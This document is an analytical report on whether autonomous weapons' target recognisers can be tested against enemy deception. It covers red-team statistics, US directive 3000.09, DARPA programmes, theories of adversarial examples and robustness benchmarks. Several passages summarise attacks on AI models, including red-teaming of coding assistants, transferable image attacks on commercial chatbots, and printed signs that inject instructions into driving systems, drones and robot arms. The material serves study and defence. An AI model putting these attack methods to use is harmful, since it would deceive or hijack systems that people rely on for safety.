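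Testing many tricks takes more trials of each. To be 95 per cent confident about 20 tricks at once, testers have to allow for the chance of being wrong about any of them, which raises the limit to about 6/n. Bringing the limit down to 2 per cent for all 20 takes 300 trials of each, or 6,000 in total. The enemy can also combine tricks, and 20 tricks make 190 pairs.

Testing a weapon against twenty tricks does not establish a limit on how often a twenty-first will succeed. The masking defences described earlier are a partial exception, because their guarantee covers untested patches, but only up to a chosen size.

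A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems as an enemy would. It can look for the twenty-first trick by changing its methods after each failure. The 3/n rule no longer applies to its individual attempts, because each may be a different trick, but it could apply to whole teams. If five independent red teams with the same time and money all fail, the exact formula gives 95 per cent confidence that a similar sixth team's chance of success is below about 45 per cent. That is a weak assurance, and the enemy may have more time, more money or a captured weapon.

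A red team can also fail because of its method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the published neural network defences it examined, though their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a red team that attacked AI coding assistants in two rounds. Its success rate against one assistant rose from 22 per cent in the first round to over 90 per cent in the second, after it had replaced its method. The comparison is inexact, because the team had to match the anonymous assistants across rounds by the wording of their refusals. Trying thousands of prompts also costs far less than trying thousands of dummies. Still, a tester who had stopped after the first round would have thought that assistant fairly robust.

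### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They cover any weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, whether or not an operator can step in. The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by spoofing and decoys.

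Scharre (2023) points out that the Pentagon replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence" in the directive, and calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will respond to an enemy's next countermeasure. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, how many trials are needed or what the maximum error rate is. It leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

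Several other requirements bear on deception:

- Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data.
- Someone must monitor the weapon after fielding for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures.
- If the expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside an earlier approval, senior officials must review the weapon again, before development and before fielding.
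- A weapon that can't keep to its intended time, area and other limits must end the attack or ask an operator.

A weapon without a link can't request input from an operator, so it has to end the attack. It also can't send back data on its failures, which makes the monitoring difficult. The directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders could exercise that judgement before launch, and the directive does not require a person to confirm each target. In cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, but this waiver does not cover the separate testing section. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

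The directive may be about to change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to update it and to adopt AI faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing. In mid-August, before the 90-day deadline for the update, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of current directives, still had the January 2023 version. Congress also has draft rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate's version as more specific than the House's and its path through the full Congress as uncertain.

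DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon discloses little about its reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't easily check how it applies the directive. The available evidence about testing in general is not encouraging. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. In February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. Many of those programmes don't involve autonomous weapons, but a cheap attack drone is the kind of weapon an army would want to field quickly.

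A second GAO audit, from October, surveyed AI projects, including some for recognising targets and finding camouflaged objects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. This admission doesn't show that the target recognition and camouflage projects skipped tests against decoys.

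### From patches in the laboratory to vehicles in the field

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), the first of its two programmes on deceiving AI. GARD's public results are mostly tools for other researchers. They include Armory, software for running attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Such tools let a developer compare two defences fairly, but they don't measure how often an enemy would deceive a particular weapon.

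The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to supply that kind of evidence. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. On its programme page, DARPA says the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

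According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's red team will plan for four months, spend nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in exercises, go through a similar stage with drones, and finally write up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, argues that earlier work focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links, the training data or the surroundings.

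DARPA's plan includes an enemy who adapts. When a prospective bidder asked whether attackers could watch the vehicles and react between runs, DARPA (2025) answered that the red team would learn from its assessments. DARPA also promised to test poisoned training data. One contractor, Kitware, has $4 million to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

These accounts describe plans and give no success rates. Even good results might not transfer well to attack drones, because the tasks Bastian mentions are carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. A truck can fail safely by stopping in front of a strange object, but an attack drone that makes a mistake can destroy the object.

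### What a lawyer can approve

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. States rarely publish such reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how states have assessed target recognisers.

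A lawyer reviewing an ordinary shell can rely on test firings because the next shell will behave much the same. A recogniser's behaviour depends on what the enemy puts in front of it, and retraining it to counter a newly found trick changes the recogniser itself. The directive requires legal reviews for modifications but doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a modification. Reviewing every update would be slow, but a single review at the start would soon be out of date. One workable compromise is for the lawyer to approve fixed limits on use, such as only in open country with no civilians, and a set of tests that every update must pass.

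Those tests take time too. In the earlier example of a 10-day retraining cycle, adding 10 days of testing would let each trick work two-thirds of the time instead of a third. Skipping the tests risks missing a failure like that of the Dutch detector, which got worse at recognising one kind of camouflage after training on artificial pictures of it.

### Are red teams and fast updates enough?

Supporters of this approach can fairly say that no weapon has ever passed a test against every possible countermeasure. The AIM-9P rejected American flares in trials but followed Soviet ones, and armies still kept using heat-seeking missiles. Red teams tend to find the easiest tricks first, and each one that developers fix makes the next harder for the enemy. GAO recommends more iterative testing for weapons in general, as leading companies do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which deals with AI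 in general, adds that red teaming has to be part of a wider programme of tests.

Human confirmation has not passed a demanding test either. If a planner rejects the software because some unknown trick might defeat it, the same objection applies to a person watching blurred video.

But fast updates depend on developers finding out about failures, and a weapon without a link doesn't report them. If the red team misses a trick, it may fool many drones before the developers learn of it. Fast updates then protect only the people near later targets.

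If a weapon searches an area with no civilians and its mistakes waste only drones, commanders can accept a high worst-case error. They still need evidence that the area is empty of civilians and that the weapon will stay inside it, even if someone spoofs its position. The claim that no test could ever support release without human confirmation is therefore too sweeping.

Tests can support a much stronger claim about ordinary buses in a town, because testers can sample them and nobody is altering them to look like targets. If the recogniser rejects 300 varied buses without an error, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent per bus. But a drone that passes 20 buses in one flight could still have up to an 18 per cent chance of attacking one, if its errors are independent. Showing that this chance is probably below 1 per cent per flight would take about 6,000 buses without an error, and the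 result would not cover a bus that the enemy had painted.

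## What does this show about machine perception under hostile inputs?

Neural networks are harder to fool with altered images than they were ten years ago, but even the most robust ones on the main public ranking get about a quarter or more of the images wrong under attack. Networks used outside weapons have the same weakness. For more than a decade, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, usually without a person noticing the change. A printed patch is a physical adversarial example that is easy to see.

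### Why a small change can matter so much

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the right label well but are easily altered and mean nothing to people. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of trucks than of sheds. Training makes a network rely on any pattern that reduces its errors, so it would come to depend on the texture as well as the wheels. An attacker could then add the texture to a picture of a shed so that the network labels it a truck, although people would still see a shed.

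*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists among the known results that a network can learn from adversarial examples alone. Researchers alter pictures of dogs until one network classifies them as cats, label them "cat" and train a second network on them. The second network can then recognise ordinary cats, so the alterations must carry real information about cats.

On this account, a larger network trained in the usual way will depend on the same patterns, so attacks designed on a small network may work against it too. Size would help only if developers also changed the training, for instance by adding adversarial examples with correct labels (adversarial training).

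Another possibility is that networks need far more examples to become robust than to become accurate, as Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018. If so, more data should steadily reduce the problem. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes two less hopeful possibilities, that no robust classifier exists for some tasks or that finding one takes too much computation. In the second case, more data won't help without a better training method.

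Geometric accounts start from the number of values in a picture, which is n = 1,228,800 for a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of these values, with every weight of size w, and an attacker could change each value by at most ε. Random changes mostly cancel and typically shift the score by εw√n. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change shifts it by εwn, about 1,100 times as much. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* calls this kind of explanation one of the most widely accepted, but notes that classifiers that really are weighted sums are not always vulnerable.

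Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit that applies to any classifier, though only for artificial data on spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest misclassified point is at most roughly

z/√n

where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a share of a bell curve equal to the error rate. Take n = 3,072, the number of colour values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. With an error rate of 1 per cent, z is 2.3 and the distance is 0.04, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the distance only to 0.09. A classifier that was ten thousand times as accurate would therefore be about twice as hard to fool.

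Real photographs occupy a thin part of the space of possible pictures rather than spreading evenly over a sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that many directions therefore lead out of that part.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a geometric explanation of adversarial examples on real networks. They sampled the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. For an ordinary network and 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the set extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class extended in about 10. Most of what such a network confidently labels "cat" looks like noise to a person, and the set extends in so many directions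 that any picture of a dog lies close to it.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but the most robust network's set still had about 250 dimensions. This correlation is consistent with the geometric account but doesn't prove it. Robust networks usually assign only 60 to 70 per cent confidence to pictures they classify correctly, so a 90 per cent threshold selects more extreme images for these networks, which could explain some of the difference in dimensions.

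On this account, a larger model becomes robust only if its classes become far narrower. Training on more data had not narrowed the classes of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The set of images it matched to a caption had over 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and the figure was much the same for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

### What scale has bought so far

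*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 per cent. At the rate for data, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower it by only about 13 per cent. The attacks were mostly masks, image corruption and changes of style, which are easier to withstand than attacks designed by an opponent who studies the network.

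When attackers calculate changes to an image for a particular network, the network's size alone seems to give no protection. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), three sizes of one model all fell below 1.6 per cent mean average precision. Size did help when combined with a simple filter, which rounds each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. The filter worked best on the largest model, bringing it back to 88.9 per cent against one of the attacks. But earlier defences also did well until attackers designed around them, so the filter needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

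RobustBench publicly ranks networks by their accuracy on pictures altered by a standard set of attacks. The attacks may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8 in the small CIFAR pictures and up to 4 in the larger ImageNet ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 networks in the ranking with ordinary ones.

| Pictures | Best ordinary network, no attack | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack |
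|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Salvatore and colleagues found that an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8 per cent to zero under attack, so the figures in the last column are a large improvement. That improvement reduces accuracy on unaltered images, by 12 percentage points on ImageNet. A weapon with such a reduction would make more mistakes when nobody was trying to deceive it.

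The newest network on the ranking is from 2024, so companies may have better ones. However, a stronger attack could only lower these scores.

### The largest models

Large vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, are much more capable than a drone's recogniser but still make elementary visual mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

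Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do easily.

Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use. The gap between 97 and 86 per cent matters more here than either number, because an enemy who finds the one variant that the system gets wrong can keep using it.

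Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested deliberate attacks on commercial models. They used public networks to calculate small changes to 1,000 pictures, then asked the commercial models to describe the altered pictures. An attack succeeded if another model scored the description as similar enough to the content the attackers had chosen.

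| Model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71% | 81% |

In a smaller test on six slightly older models, the most effective of six filters cut the new attack's average success rate from 86 to 59 per cent. The attack could make changes up to four times as large as RobustBench allows for ImageNet. The August 2026 test did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that such attacks can also work through the ordinary websites of commercial chatbots. Three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These were selected examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the attacks succeed.

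All of these attackers edited an image file. An enemy on the ground can't edit what a drone's camera records, so they have to change the scene in front of it.

Giving a model more time to reason might make it harder to fool. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra reasoning often pushed the success rate of attacks on two OpenAI models toward zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, report that the effect reverses if attackers can see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that the benefit depends on how developers trained the model. If an altered image has corrupted the model's internal description of the scene, further reasoning starts from false information. A drone closing on its target also has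 little time for extra reasoning.

### Signs that give orders

A model that can read can be deceived by written instructions, which don't affect a simpler recogniser. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by placing such instructions where cameras would pick them up. Its best success rates were 95.5 per cent against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 72.8 per cent against simulated drone landings. Against a real robot vehicle, the attack succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time. Showing a sign is often not enough to deceive the system. When a sign read "Proceed", the driving system ignored it and stopped for pedestrians, but it obeyed the same word in different colours.

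Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit. The notes redirected the planned action in 27 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Hiding all text from the model stopped every attack, though it would also keep a robot from reading labels it needs. These are older models, and the fixes were simple, so this weakness looks easier to manage than attacks that alter pixels.

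A more selective defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right. The protected version treated the billboard as irrelevant, and in a drone-landing test it rejected misleading text because people were standing in the landing area.

Robots can also be vulnerable to patterns without words. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that an 18-centimetre printed patch cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. The patch faced the camera from a fixed stand, which is much easier for an attacker than using a patch on a roof to fool a passing drone.

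If the V2U runs YOLOv5, as reported, a written order in view of its camera would have no effect, because YOLOv5 outputs only bounding boxes and scores. A future drone with a vision-language model might identify a "tank" as a printed sheet on a bus, but it might also follow instructions written on a sign.

### Other systems with opponents

People already rely on machine classification where someone wants to deceive it. How well it works there depends on more than the classifier's accuracy.

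| System | Can someone reverse an error? | Do developers learn of failures? | Is there a second source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Usually, by moving the message | Yes, when users report it | The sender's record and other users' reports |
| Face recognition at a border | A wrong refusal, yes; a wrong admission, with difficulty | Refusals, yes; impostors who get through, often not | Passport, databases and an officer |
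| Driverless car | Not after a crash, but it can often brake in time | Yes, from the car's recordings | Other sensors, maps and sometimes remote staff |
| Weapon without a link | Not after the attack | Only if someone else observes the result or recovers the weapon | Only what it carries, or other weapons nearby |

Spammers have adapted for decades, and email is still usable. If one recipient in 1,000 reports a new trick and the provider responds after 100 reports, the trick will have reached about 100,000 people, most of whom lost a few seconds. A fraudulent message can do lasting harm, which is why banks add their own checks. In the earlier example of painted trucks, commanders needed about 30 observed drone flights to notice that something had changed, and a failed flight can end with an explosion in the wrong place.

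The border gate is closer to the weapon in one respect, because an impostor who gets through has no reason to report it. But the border agency controls the lighting, distance and camera angle, and an impostor who fails risks being caught by a nearby officer. A weapon's opponent controls much of the scene and can test decoys on a captured recogniser without that risk.

Most of what a driverless car encounters was not put there to deceive it. When the software is unsure, the car can often slow down safely and continue later. A one-way drone can abort, but aborting ends its mission and may mean losing the drone.

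A weapon without a link therefore has no way to undo its attack and no dependable report of its failures. It still has some access to a second source of information, since it can carry several sensors or receive data from another drone, but it can't request information that nobody loaded before launch.

### Manageable or permanently open?

Some evidence supports optimism about machine perception under attack. Among the networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied, one from 2020 kept 60 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and one from 2023 kept 71 per cent, while the 2024 leader keeps 75. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. An enemy in the field also has a harder job than a researcher with an image file. More sensors make deception more expensive, and fast retraining shortens the time each trick works. Perception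 only has to be good enough to make deception cost more than it is worth.

The objection is that an opponent can develop new attacks after the model is fixed. Jia and colleagues tested several generations of attack on one unchanged model, GPT-5.5. An earlier method succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the new one 70 per cent, so anyone who had relied on the first figure would have badly overestimated the model's robustness. Developers can retrain a model against a new attack once they know about it, but the weapon's lack of feedback makes such attacks hard to discover.

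Robustness research can also offer only limited help against decoys. Researchers usually call a network robust if its answer stays the same under changes that would not alter a person's answer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that even robust networks do not sort images as people do. But a network that did would still accept a good inflatable tank, because people do too. Better training could remove many errors that only machines make, but guarding against a convincing dummy would still depend on the other sensors and on whoever chose the search area.
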